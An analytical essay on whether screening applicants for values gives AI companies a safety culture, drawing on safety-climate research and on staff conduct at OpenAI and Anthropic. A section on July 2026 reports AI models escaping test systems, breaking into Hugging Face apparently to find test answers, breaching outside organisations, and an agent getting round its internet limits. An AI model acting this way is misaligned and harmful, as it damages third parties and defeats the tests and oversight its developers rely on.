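Defenders also say that screening at hiring is only the first step, since people change and managers can notice. The National Research Council cites research showing that few attackers act spontaneously and that most give signs beforehand. But this research starts with people who did harm, so it doesn't measure how many other employees show the same signs. If ten of 10,000 employees are future attackers, and 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else show such signs, only about one in 63 of the employees showing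 signs is a future attacker.

Still, a false alarm during employment can do much less harm than one at hiring. A manager who notices that someone is drinking heavily can offer help and give them other work for a month. NSABB thought that worrying behaviour usually had a temporary cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. A month of other work does little harm to an employee who was never dangerous, so the employer can reasonably act on weak evidence.

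This works only if colleagues report their concerns, which they did not do at Malmstrom or in Ivins's laboratory. They may be more willing to report someone if doing so doesn't end that person's career. The military lets people regain their certification, but the 2009 pathogen rules permanently barred anyone with a disqualifying fact in their past, however old.

The main American pilots' union has gone further, according to the National Research Council, by using trained volunteers to deal with pilots whose colleagues think they should not be flying because of stress or personal conflicts. The volunteers keep no written records and are independent of airline management, which supports the arrangement because it saves money. A pilot can therefore get help for a colleague without reporting them to management. This secrecy encourages reports but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how well the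 system works.

### Screening out the dangerous few

Unlike culture interviews, these reliability programmes are used to find reasons to exclude people who otherwise seem suitable. They can succeed without changing what the average employee is like. Even if the pathogen check had perfectly identified the least conscientious 0.6 per cent of applicants, rejecting them would have raised average conscientiousness by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

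An AI company that wants most of its staff to put safety first has to reject many more people, but false alarms are a smaller problem for it. If 20 per cent of applicants would halt unsafe work, as in the earlier examples, even a weak screen can noticeably raise their share among the people hired. The failures at Malmstrom and in the Ivins case are therefore not strong evidence against culture interviews, but they are better evidence that even well-chosen staff need continued monitoring.

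AI companies also need to guard against a few dangerous employees, such as one who would steal a secret model. Limiting access to the model would do more to prevent theft than any interview.

The two aims can even conflict. Bunn and Sagan report that disgruntled workers were behind many known incidents at nuclear facilities, so a reliability programme has good reason to treat anger at an employer as a warning sign. But an engineer may be just as angry because managers ignored a failed safety test. If those managers also decide who is reliable enough to keep their access, they can remove the person the culture interview was supposed to find. An AI company that adopted continuing observation would need someone outside the engineer's chain of command to make that decision.

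## Do safety-minded employees create a safety culture?

The missile officers who cheated at Malmstrom had passed strict screening, and the Air Force inquiry put much of the blame on their leaders. If leaders matter that much, a company that wants a safety culture should perhaps focus more on whom it promotes to manager than on whom it hires. Schneider argued nearly the opposite, that an organisation gets its character from the people in it. Researchers have mostly studied this by surveying employees about safety climate, then checking whether climate, leadership or personality is most closely related to how safely people work.

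### How researchers measure safety climate

A climate survey asks employees how far they agree with statements about their workplace, such as "My manager would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety check". Each employee's answers give only that person's perception, so researchers average them across a team, site or company to get the shared view. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) distinguishes a climate's level, which is this average, from its strength, which is how closely employees agree with each other. Two teams could both average three out of five, one because everybody answers three and the other because half answer five and half answer one. The second team's manager may protect some people and rush others, which you couldn't tell from the average.

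Some questionnaires also ask whether the job is dangerous. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, argue that this question doesn't belong in a climate survey, because firefighting is dangerous however well managers run the fire service. They found that including it made climate look more closely related to past injuries than it was. An AI company could make a similar mistake by asking staff how worried they are about AI. If it screens applicants for this worry, it would probably get high scores even if its managers ignored warnings.

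### Climate, leadership and personality compared

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of what predicts safety behaviour and accidents. Its measure of safety behaviour covered compliance and participation, and participation included speaking up and whistleblowing. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Predictor | Safety behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
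|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to work safely | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Motivation to work safely | 0.57 | too few studies |
| Safety climate, group average | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Safety climate, one person's view | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Leadership | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Liking for risk | −0.28 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |

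Safety climate is much more closely related to safety behaviour than conscientiousness is. It also seems to matter slightly more for voluntary acts (participation) than for following rules (compliance). Individual perceptions of climate had a correlation of 0.59 with participation and 0.48 with compliance, though the margins of error overlap. This is encouraging for an AI company that wants staff to object as well as follow procedures.

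For accidents, the comparison is less clear. Conscientiousness correlated more strongly with accidents than leadership or an individual's view of the climate did, although the conscientiousness estimate comes from only 852 people. Group climate had the strongest correlation of all, but a correlation between groups can't fairly be compared with one between individuals, because averaging removes much of the chance variation between people and so makes correlations larger. For example, suppose a fifth of the variation in both climate ratings and accidents is shared by everyone in a group, the shared parts correlate at −0.6, and the rest is chance. The correlation would be −0.12 between individuals but −0.43 between averages for groups of ten.

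The table also understates the influence of leaders, because "leadership" here means how managers behave in general, while their attention to safety counts as part of climate. Employees' views of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of 0.40 with safety behaviour. Climate in this research also includes whether hiring, training and rewards contribute to safety. At group level, this part of climate had a correlation of −0.46 with accidents, though that figure comes from only three samples and doesn't separate hiring from training or rewards. Because climate includes hiring, evidence that climate matters is not necessarily evidence against screening.

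*A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) similarly found that perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety behaviour, but that agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism explained a substantial share that climate did not.

Hiring and climate can be roughly compared using their uncorrected correlations with safety behaviour, which were 0.15 for conscientiousness and 0.39 for an individual's view of the safety climate. If the first correlation held among applicants, hiring the top 20 per cent on conscientiousness would raise average safety behaviour by about 0.21 standard deviations, about the same as the weaker screen in the earlier examples. If the climate correlation came entirely from climate changing behaviour, managers could match that gain by improving the climate by about half a standard deviation.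 If only half of it did, they would need to improve the climate by a full standard deviation, which may be much harder than changing an interview.

### Accidents also change the climate

The calculation depends on how much of the correlation is causal, and Christian and colleagues had little evidence on this because only 12 of their 90 studies followed people over time. The others measured climate and safety at the same time, or compared current climate with past accidents. An employee who saw a colleague get hurt last year may reasonably conclude that managers don't care about safety. The survey would then record a poor climate alongside an accident that the climate may not have caused.

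In their review of injuries, Beus and colleagues separated studies by whether safety climate or injuries came first. At group level, the correlation was −0.24 between climate and later injuries, and −0.29 between injuries and later climate. The difference could be chance, but injuries clearly predict climate at least about as well as climate predicts injuries. Of the parts of climate they examined, management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries most reliably, with a correlation of −0.30.

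Even if workplaces with a better safety climate later have fewer injuries, the climate may not be the cause. Old machinery may have injured people last year, which harmed the climate, and may injure more people this year. A profitable company may be able to afford both new machinery and patient managers. Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, perhaps because managers, equipment and the climate itself had changed by then.

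Self-reports seem to be less of a problem here than in research on integrity tests. In the review by Christian and colleagues, group climate correlated at −0.42 with accidents in official and medical records, compared with −0.21 with self-reported accidents, though only two samples used self-reports. Records can also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline. If employees hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the records suggest.

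This research would be even harder at AI companies, because they have few accidents to count. Staff might rate the safety climate highly only because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. After a serious incident, the ratings could fall just as managers started to take more care.

### Does a group's personality shape its climate?

*Personality as a Multilevel Predictor of Climate* (Beus, Muñoz and Arthur, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on whether safety-minded people create a safety climate. It examined emotional stability and locus of control (how far people believe they control events in their lives). Work groups that differed in these traits also differed in safety climate, and the association was more than two and a half times as strong between groups as between individuals.

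This supports Schneider's view that a group's composition matters. Several calm colleagues who believe accidents are preventable may correct one another's mistakes and come to expect careful work. But averaging probably explains some of the difference between the group and individual results, as in the calculation above. People's traits may also affect their survey answers, since an anxious employee could rate the same manager as more careless than a calm colleague would. A frightening workplace may also make people less emotionally stable and less confident that they control events.

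The traits matter too. Neither is an ethical value, and an AI company's culture interview isn't designed to find either one. Someone can have deep moral concerns about AI and still believe nothing they do will make a difference. If the finding about locus of control applies to AI companies, interviewers might learn more by asking applicants what they have managed to change at work than by asking how much they worry.

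Managers also seem to create different climates within one company. *A multilevel model of safety climate* found that safety climate varied between groups in the same organisation, and attributed this to supervisors' discretion in carrying out formal procedures. The organisation's overall climate affected safety behaviour only through each group's climate. A company that gives every applicant the same culture interview could still have one team that stops for a failed test and another that doesn't. But supervisors may choose their own team members, so some of the variation could come from hiring.

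A meta-analysis by He and colleagues combined 136 studies to rank the possible causes of safety climate. The quality of relationships and exchanges between people at work had the strongest association with safety climate, followed by the general organisational climate and leadership. Hiring could plausibly improve relationships if it brings in people who share information, but managers can also improve them by listening to staff. Most of the studies measured causes and safety climate at the same time, so the ranking may partly reflect people enjoying working together more when their workplace is already safe.

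*A multilevel integration of personality, climate, self-regulation, and performance* (Wallace and Chen, 2006) studied 254 employees in 50 work groups. Employees' conscientiousness and their group's safety climate both predicted how much they focused on achieving gains and on avoiding mistakes. This focus helped explain their productivity and safety. Hiring and management may therefore both work partly by changing what employees pay attention to. If so, a company with excellent managers would gain less from screening applicants than one with poor managers, because its staff would already be paying attention to mistakes.

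### How workplaces change the people in them

Research on finance offers stronger evidence that colleagues change one another's conduct. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used records of American financial advisers' careers and misconduct. Dishonest advisers may choose to work together, so the researchers studied mergers between firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. They compared branches of the same firm in the same merger, so a change in company policy couldn't easily explain the differences. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if their new colleagues had a history of it, and the effect was stronger between demographically similar colleagues.

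This finding suggests that an honest person can become less honest around dishonest colleagues, which an interview at hiring can't prevent. But it also makes each hiring decision more important, since one bad colleague can affect several others. If every ten acts of misconduct lead colleagues to commit another five, rejecting an applicant who would have committed ten prevents fifteen. The earlier calculations of how far a screen can change a workforce counted only new employees' own conduct, so they may underestimate the effect of a screen that works.

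Cheating customers is different from staying silent about a hazard, and researchers haven't shown that caution spreads between colleagues the way cheating does. But the Palermo experiment suggests that refusal can spread, at least among people in the same room.

*Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether a professional culture can make people dishonest. The researchers asked some employees of a large international bank about their jobs and others about unrelated matters, such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which results would earn them money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average about half wins. The employees asked about unrelated matters were honest on average, while those asked about their jobs reported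 too many wins. Similar reminders of work had no such effect on people in other industries.

The result suggested that banks employed fairly honest people whose idea of their profession made them cheat. But when Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region (*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, 2019), the reminder did not make them significantly more dishonest. Banking cultures may differ between places, or the original result may have been partly luck. Banks that agree to such a study may also be unusually confident in their staff. The first experiment is not enough to conclude that bankers in general become dishonest at work, let alone that a few questions about AI safety would make engineers more careful.

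The merger study is better evidence about culture because the advisers worked with their new colleagues for much longer than the few minutes over which the effect of a reminder was tested.

### The danger of hiring people who agree

Screening applicants for shared beliefs could raise the average concern for safety among employees but leave the company with fewer people who doubt its plan. Someone who thinks a safety-minded company should build powerful AI before others do may work carefully on each model and never ask whether the company should build the next one. An interviewer could easily see an applicant who does ask as a poor fit.

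Groups that agree at the start tend to look for evidence that they are right. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey gave groups a business decision and let them choose which further articles to read. Groups whose members already agreed preferred articles that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did. A company that hires people with the same view and asks one of them to play the sceptic may therefore lose much of the benefit of a real one.

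A sceptic can improve a group's decision even when the sceptic is wrong. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which members of small groups received different information about job candidates. The best candidate was hard to identify unless members pooled what they knew. Groups that disagreed at first made better decisions than groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, even when none of their members had initially preferred the best one. Disagreement seems to have made them discuss the information for longer and more thoroughly. But these were short exercises with strangers, and a disagreement that lasts for years in a company could make people stop talking to one another.

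Similar people may also miss the same problems. Suppose ten people review a model and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing any given flaw. If they think independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 97 per cent. Now suppose they all share an assumption that hides one flaw in five. Even if each person still notices 30 per cent of flaws on average, the group will notice only 79 per cent. Making all ten more willing to object wouldn't help with the hidden flaws, because none of them would see those flaws.

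However, people may find it easier to object when they trust that their colleagues want the same thing. An engineer who says "this model isn't safe enough" at a company where everyone cares about safety is appealing to a shared goal, but at another company the same remark might sound like an attack on the business. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Amy Edmondson, 1999) found that team members at a manufacturing company who felt safe taking interpersonal risks were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (Dominic Packer, 2008) argued that people who identify strongly with a group will sometimes challenge it because they think it is harming itself.

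But shared values don't guarantee that kind of trust. Edmondson's teams worked for the same company, yet how safe people felt speaking up varied between teams and depended partly on their leaders. Strong loyalty can also keep people quiet if they think criticism would help a rival. An employee who believes a less careful competitor will win if their company slows down has a moral reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

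A company can resolve most of the disagreement between these two views by separating values from beliefs about strategy. It could require honesty and concern for other people from everyone, then deliberately hire people who disagree about how dangerous AI is and what the company should do about it. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates about their concerns with its direction, which could help it find such people if interviewers reward serious answers. But asking whether an applicant shares the mission could favor people who already agree with the company's strategy, because the mission usually includes a plan.

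### What regulators and researchers ask of AI companies

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign its safety and security chapter to promote a healthy risk culture. In its examples of such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and those who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives. Staff use the reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The company also reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

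None of the code's examples of a healthy culture involves hiring people with the right values. The code mostly treats culture as something leaders produce through rules, incentives and their own behaviour. This fits the evidence that management's commitment to safety predicts injuries better than any other part of safety climate. The anonymous surveys the code describes resemble safety climate surveys. But these are only examples, so a company could cite a yearly email about whistleblowing as evidence of a healthy culture while its staff remained afraid to object.

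AI companies promise little in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance, which includes risk culture as well as audits and board oversight, was 20 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so most could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

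Several of the gaps would affect an employee who wanted to object. The frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. An engineer who passed a demanding culture interview might still not know whom to tell about a failed test, or whether that person could stop the release.

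These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. According to Stelling and colleagues, a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid detailed promises. Anthropic has both the highest score and the best-documented culture interview, so comparing it with its rivals couldn't easily separate the effects of governance from those of hiring.

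Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety comes from how people, machines, incentives and rules interact, so a company can't achieve it by adding one good component. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. On this view, a carefully chosen employee is another component, and hiring enough of them probably wouldn't create a safety culture.

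Their main evidence is disasters in which people inside the organisation already knew about the danger. Some people working on the space shuttle Challenger knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not act. Boeing suppressed safety work on a new part of the 737 MAX under business pressure. If concerned staff were already present, hiring more of them might have made little difference unless the organisations also changed how they handled warnings.

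That conclusion is plausible, but histories of disasters can't show how often the same conditions do no harm. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preconditions for disaster, such as constant rush and a dislike of bad news, are common across information technology. Most companies with these problems never have a famous catastrophe. The histories also leave out cases in which one stubborn employee prevented an accident, because successful launches don't lead to public inquiries.

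Kroll and colleagues also criticise the community most worried about AI catastrophes for concentrating on technical solutions and ignoring decades of research on accidents. If this criticism is right, an AI company that hires mainly from that community will lack some of the knowledge it needs. But Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future systems altogether, and a company staffed only by people who agreed with them could miss those risks. A company would do better to employ both groups and have them review each other's work.

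They recommend senior roles for safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who criticise almost everything. An AI company that wants such people will need interviewers willing to hire them and managers who don't punish them for being difficult.

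## What does the conduct of AI companies show about their screens?

No AI company has published its interview scores alongside records of how the people it hired later behaved, so outsiders can judge the screens only by the public conduct of staff and leaders. Most of this record concerns Anthropic, which interviews every applicant about their values, and OpenAI, which describes no separate values interview. Employees of both companies have signed open letters, and in 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

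### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023, but he was back within days. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

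These events were close to a real version of Anthropic's share-price question. OpenAI's non-profit board, which existed to put the mission before profit, made a decision that threatened everyone's shares. Employees were about to sell some of theirs at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. One could conclude that 97 per cent of the staff put money first.

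But the directors never told staff that they had dismissed Altman over safety, so employees could reasonably think the board had just blundered. In their letter, employees accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". They also claimed the board had said that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. Even someone very worried about AI had a reason to sign, because otherwise most of OpenAI's researchers would probably move to Microsoft, where no such board would oversee them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, helped to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

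Signing was also fairly safe. Microsoft had promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted them, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match researchers' salaries. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) cites a later Business Insider report that current and former employees had been reluctant to join Microsoft, partly because they might lose money. According to Wccftech's account of the same reporting, some called the threat a bluff and others said they had felt pressure to sign. If Altman returned after 700 people had signed, he could work out who the few holdouts were.

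We can't tell from the letter which employees were safety-minded, because only 23 of the 770 didn't sign it. If a fifth of the staff, or 154 people, would have put safety first under pressure, at least 131 of them must have signed.

The letter is better evidence about the staff's power. OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its most important decision, so the board could protect the mission only as far as the staff allowed. A company therefore has reason to care whom it hires, even if it has good rules. But the letter is weak evidence about OpenAI's present staff, because the company has grown more than tenfold and most of them joined after the letter was written.

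### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. A week later, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). Metz and Ghaffary reported an early count of the signatories in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it said each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

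In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's count of signatories by employer from the evening of 28 July, the day the statement appeared. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

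The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is far too large to be chance. LinkedIn's employee counts are unreliable and probably overstate Anthropic's staff, who numbered about 5,300 two months later. But OpenAI's share would match Anthropic's only if OpenAI had as few as about 3,600 employees. The Google figure is less reliable, because some of those signatories may work in other parts of Google.

The mix of jobs at the two companies is also unlikely to explain the threefold gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related roles made up 31 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. Advertised jobs may not resemble the existing staff, but the mix of existing jobs would have to differ enormously between the companies to produce a gap that large.

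The employers' positions are a bigger reason to doubt that the culture interview explains the signatures. Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders signed, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the boss. OpenAI supported the statement too, and Altman said the company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI's best-known signatories were its chief scientist and chief research officer. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The share of staff who signed was therefore highest where the employer's support was strongest.

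That alone could produce the whole gap, even if the two workforces were equally safety-minded. Suppose 20 per cent of staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are safety-minded. If 10 per cent of that group and 1.6 per cent of their colleagues sign at OpenAI, 3.3 per cent of its staff sign overall. If the chief executive's signature makes everyone at Anthropic three times as likely to sign, 9.8 per cent of its staff do.

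Signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments some of them left on the statement's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Leo Gao, another signatory from OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" on the same website. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI builds better AI.

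Not signing doesn't show that the other 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff care less about safety. Some may have wanted a stronger statement, and others may not have heard about it in time. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, and thezvi thought the organising effort had concentrated on senior people. The count is still slight evidence that Anthropic has more staff who will publicly support slowing AI if necessary. It doesn't show whether the interview selected them, the company's reputation attracted them or their leaders persuaded them.

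Signing an earlier letter was harder, because employees took a public position while their own employers were still negotiating. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of the two companies signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This conduct is closer to what a safety screen is meant to find, and some of the signers worked at OpenAI, which appears to screen less for values.

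Two hundred people is about 1 per cent of the staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to LinkedIn's figures. Anthropic's employees can't be compared with them on this issue, because Anthropic's leaders had already taken the position that the signatories wanted, so employees who agreed with it had nothing to object to.

### Two decisions in one month

Anthropic changed its safety policy in the same month that it was refusing the Pentagon. It removed a commitment to pause AI development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

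Within weeks, Anthropic kept one costly commitment and dropped another, with almost the same staff and the same hiring process. So the kind of people it employs can't fully explain either decision. The leaders may have thought that refusing the Pentagon would protect people whatever other companies did, while pausing alone would only help a less careful rival. Or they may have dropped whichever commitment threatened the business more. The staff could be safety-minded under either explanation.

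The public record also doesn't show how many employees argued against the change. Many may have supported it for safety reasons. The 546 who signed the July statement endorsed its claim that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone, and someone who believes that a pause by one company achieves little has no strong reason to defend a promise to pause.

Critics outside the company were much harsher. Just before Anthropic went public in November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its signatories, who included two Nobel laureates, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win the trust of investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. If they are right about employees, that reputation attracts safety-minded applicants to a company that no longer lives up to it. But some signatories want AI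 to advance faster and others want it to slow down, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would do.

### The accidents of July 2026

OpenAI's accident happened while the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. The models got out of the test system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the models as extremely focused on finding a solution.

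On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Screening applicants for ethics does little to prevent mistakes like misconfigured tests.

Investigations of these accidents could still provide evidence about staff. If an engineer saw the fault and said nothing, that would count against the company's hiring or its management. If an engineer reported the fault and a manager ignored it, hiring more people like that engineer wouldn't help. If the people who set up the test were rushing to finish several other tests, a longer deadline might help more than a change in hiring. An outsider who knows only that a breach happened can't tell which explanation is right.

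Workload probably matters more as AI speeds up the companies' work. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* describes a report by the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Unless the company doubles the number of people who check that work, each person must check more in the same time. Mint reported that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. The culture interview covers only the humans, who now write little of the code but still decide what to build and when to stop.

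Both companies stopped some work after their accidents. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved engineers to security work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused more work after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

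These pauses cost money, and a reckless company might not have made them. But a company with no interest in ethics could also pause after such an accident, for fear of lawsuits, regulators and losing customers. A pause before any public embarrassment would be better evidence of concern for safety. The shelved release comes closest, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model reached the public, although the company was already under heavy scrutiny by then.

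On this record, OpenAI seems to have responded at least as strongly as Anthropic, despite its lighter screening for values. The comparison is weak evidence, because a more serious accident calls for a stronger response, and a company that looks harder for accidents will find more of them. Anthropic disclosed its breaches soon after OpenAI disclosed its own. A less careful company might never have checked for breaches, or might have found them and kept quiet.

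Chance is another reason to distrust a comparison of so few events. Suppose more careful staff gave Anthropic an average of one serious accident a year, compared with two at OpenAI. If accidents happened independently, Anthropic would still have at least as many as OpenAI in about 39 per cent of years.

### What insiders and critics think

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until 2024, thinks that Anthropic screens in some way for concern about its mission and does it decently, while OpenAI hired many people who were indifferent to its own mission. His judgement of OpenAI is stronger than his judgement of Anthropic because he worked with OpenAI's staff. He could be right about Anthropic even if its interview does little, since its staff might be more committed because of who applied.

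Dario Amodei seems less satisfied with the results. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* reports that he used that phrase about people who had left Anthropic, and suggests he meant those who had claimed to believe in the mission. The account is second-hand and the remark was private, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks. If the report is accurate, though, even the chief executive believes that some people passed the interview by giving answers they didn't mean.

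Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which works to prevent misuse of the company's models. When he left, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He saw this in himself, in wider society and in the company, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. In his account, people at Anthropic have good values but find it hard to act on them. He doesn't name a decision that went wrong in the passages The Decoder quotes, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

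Sharma's account fits what former employees told Nolan about the company's struggle to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. The reply does not cover whether the staff have changed.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He didn't say how many hold this view or why. Their fear may have nothing to do with careless employees. A company with conscientious engineers could still be the most dangerous one if it builds the most powerful models, and its good reputation may lead people to watch it less closely. Adler co-founded Guidelight, so he also helped to organise the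 statement that hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed.

Other former employees told Parmy Olson that it was difficult to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking to colleagues, she wrote in a Bloomberg column republished by NDTV. Olson doesn't say how many people she spoke to, and people who found it easy to disagree had less to tell her. She also worried that the seven founders would reinforce one another's beliefs. Experiments on groups that agree from the start give some support to that worry.

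Ivan Vendrov gave a more detailed account of Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. He came to doubt that the company was doing what mattered, because so much of its work was on commercial products such as automated customer support. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes what he wrote about his doubts: "the arguments are very persuasive, I can't win any of the arguments". He left before his shares vested. He also described leaders who could be receptive to criticism, and a co-founder who complained about a free sushi dinner because staff weren't there to get rich. Vendrov held a junior job, wrote partly from memory and warned readers not to generalize from his experience to the whole company.

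His story suggests a problem that a culture interview might make worse. He believed he needed better arguments before he could trust his doubts, and his colleagues were good at arguing. Nobody seems to have told him to be quiet. An interviewer who rewards applicants for reasoning well about AI risk may hire people who can defend the company's plan against almost any objection. An employee with a vague but correct sense that something is wrong would then struggle to persuade anyone.

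### Overruled staff or willing builders?

The record fits at least two explanations. One is that Anthropic's screen works, but its leaders and competitors decide what the company does. Sharma's farewell supports this, because he described people whose values lost out to outside pressure. So does Olson's report that the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the voting rights, since even a unanimous workforce couldn't outvote them. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but they had a popular chief executive to follow and a rich company ready to hire them all. Engineers who wanted their company to slow down would probably have no such leader or employer to go to.

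The other explanation is that the screen selects people who accept building very powerful AI. They might be careful about how to build it, but they rarely ask whether the company should. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a former employee who told The Washington Post that many colleagues think it is "responsible" for the company to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Employees who believe this would see no conflict between their ethics and keeping up with rivals, so they could answer the share-price question sincerely and still support dropping the promise to pause.

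These explanations would call for different remedies. If leaders are overruling good staff, the company should give staff more power to stop a release. If the staff already agree with the leaders, that power would change little, and the company would need to hire people who doubt its strategy.

The two explanations also predict different internal records. If leaders overrule their staff, the records should show objections to major decisions and managers' reasons for rejecting them. If staff accept the strategy, the records should show many complaints about details, such as a test that was too short, but few about whether to build the next model. Outsiders can't see these records, and the public evidence fits both explanations. Jacob Coxon, for example, may have resigned because nobody would act on objections that many colleagues shared, or because few colleagues shared them.

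Evidence that favours one explanation may still be weak. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and that Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of dropping its pledge if leaders overrule their staff and a 60 per cent chance if staff accept the strategy. Learning that the company dropped the pledge should raise their probability for the first explanation only from 50 to 57 per cent. Both explanations could also be partly true, since a company may hire people who accept its general plan and then overrule them on particular decisions.

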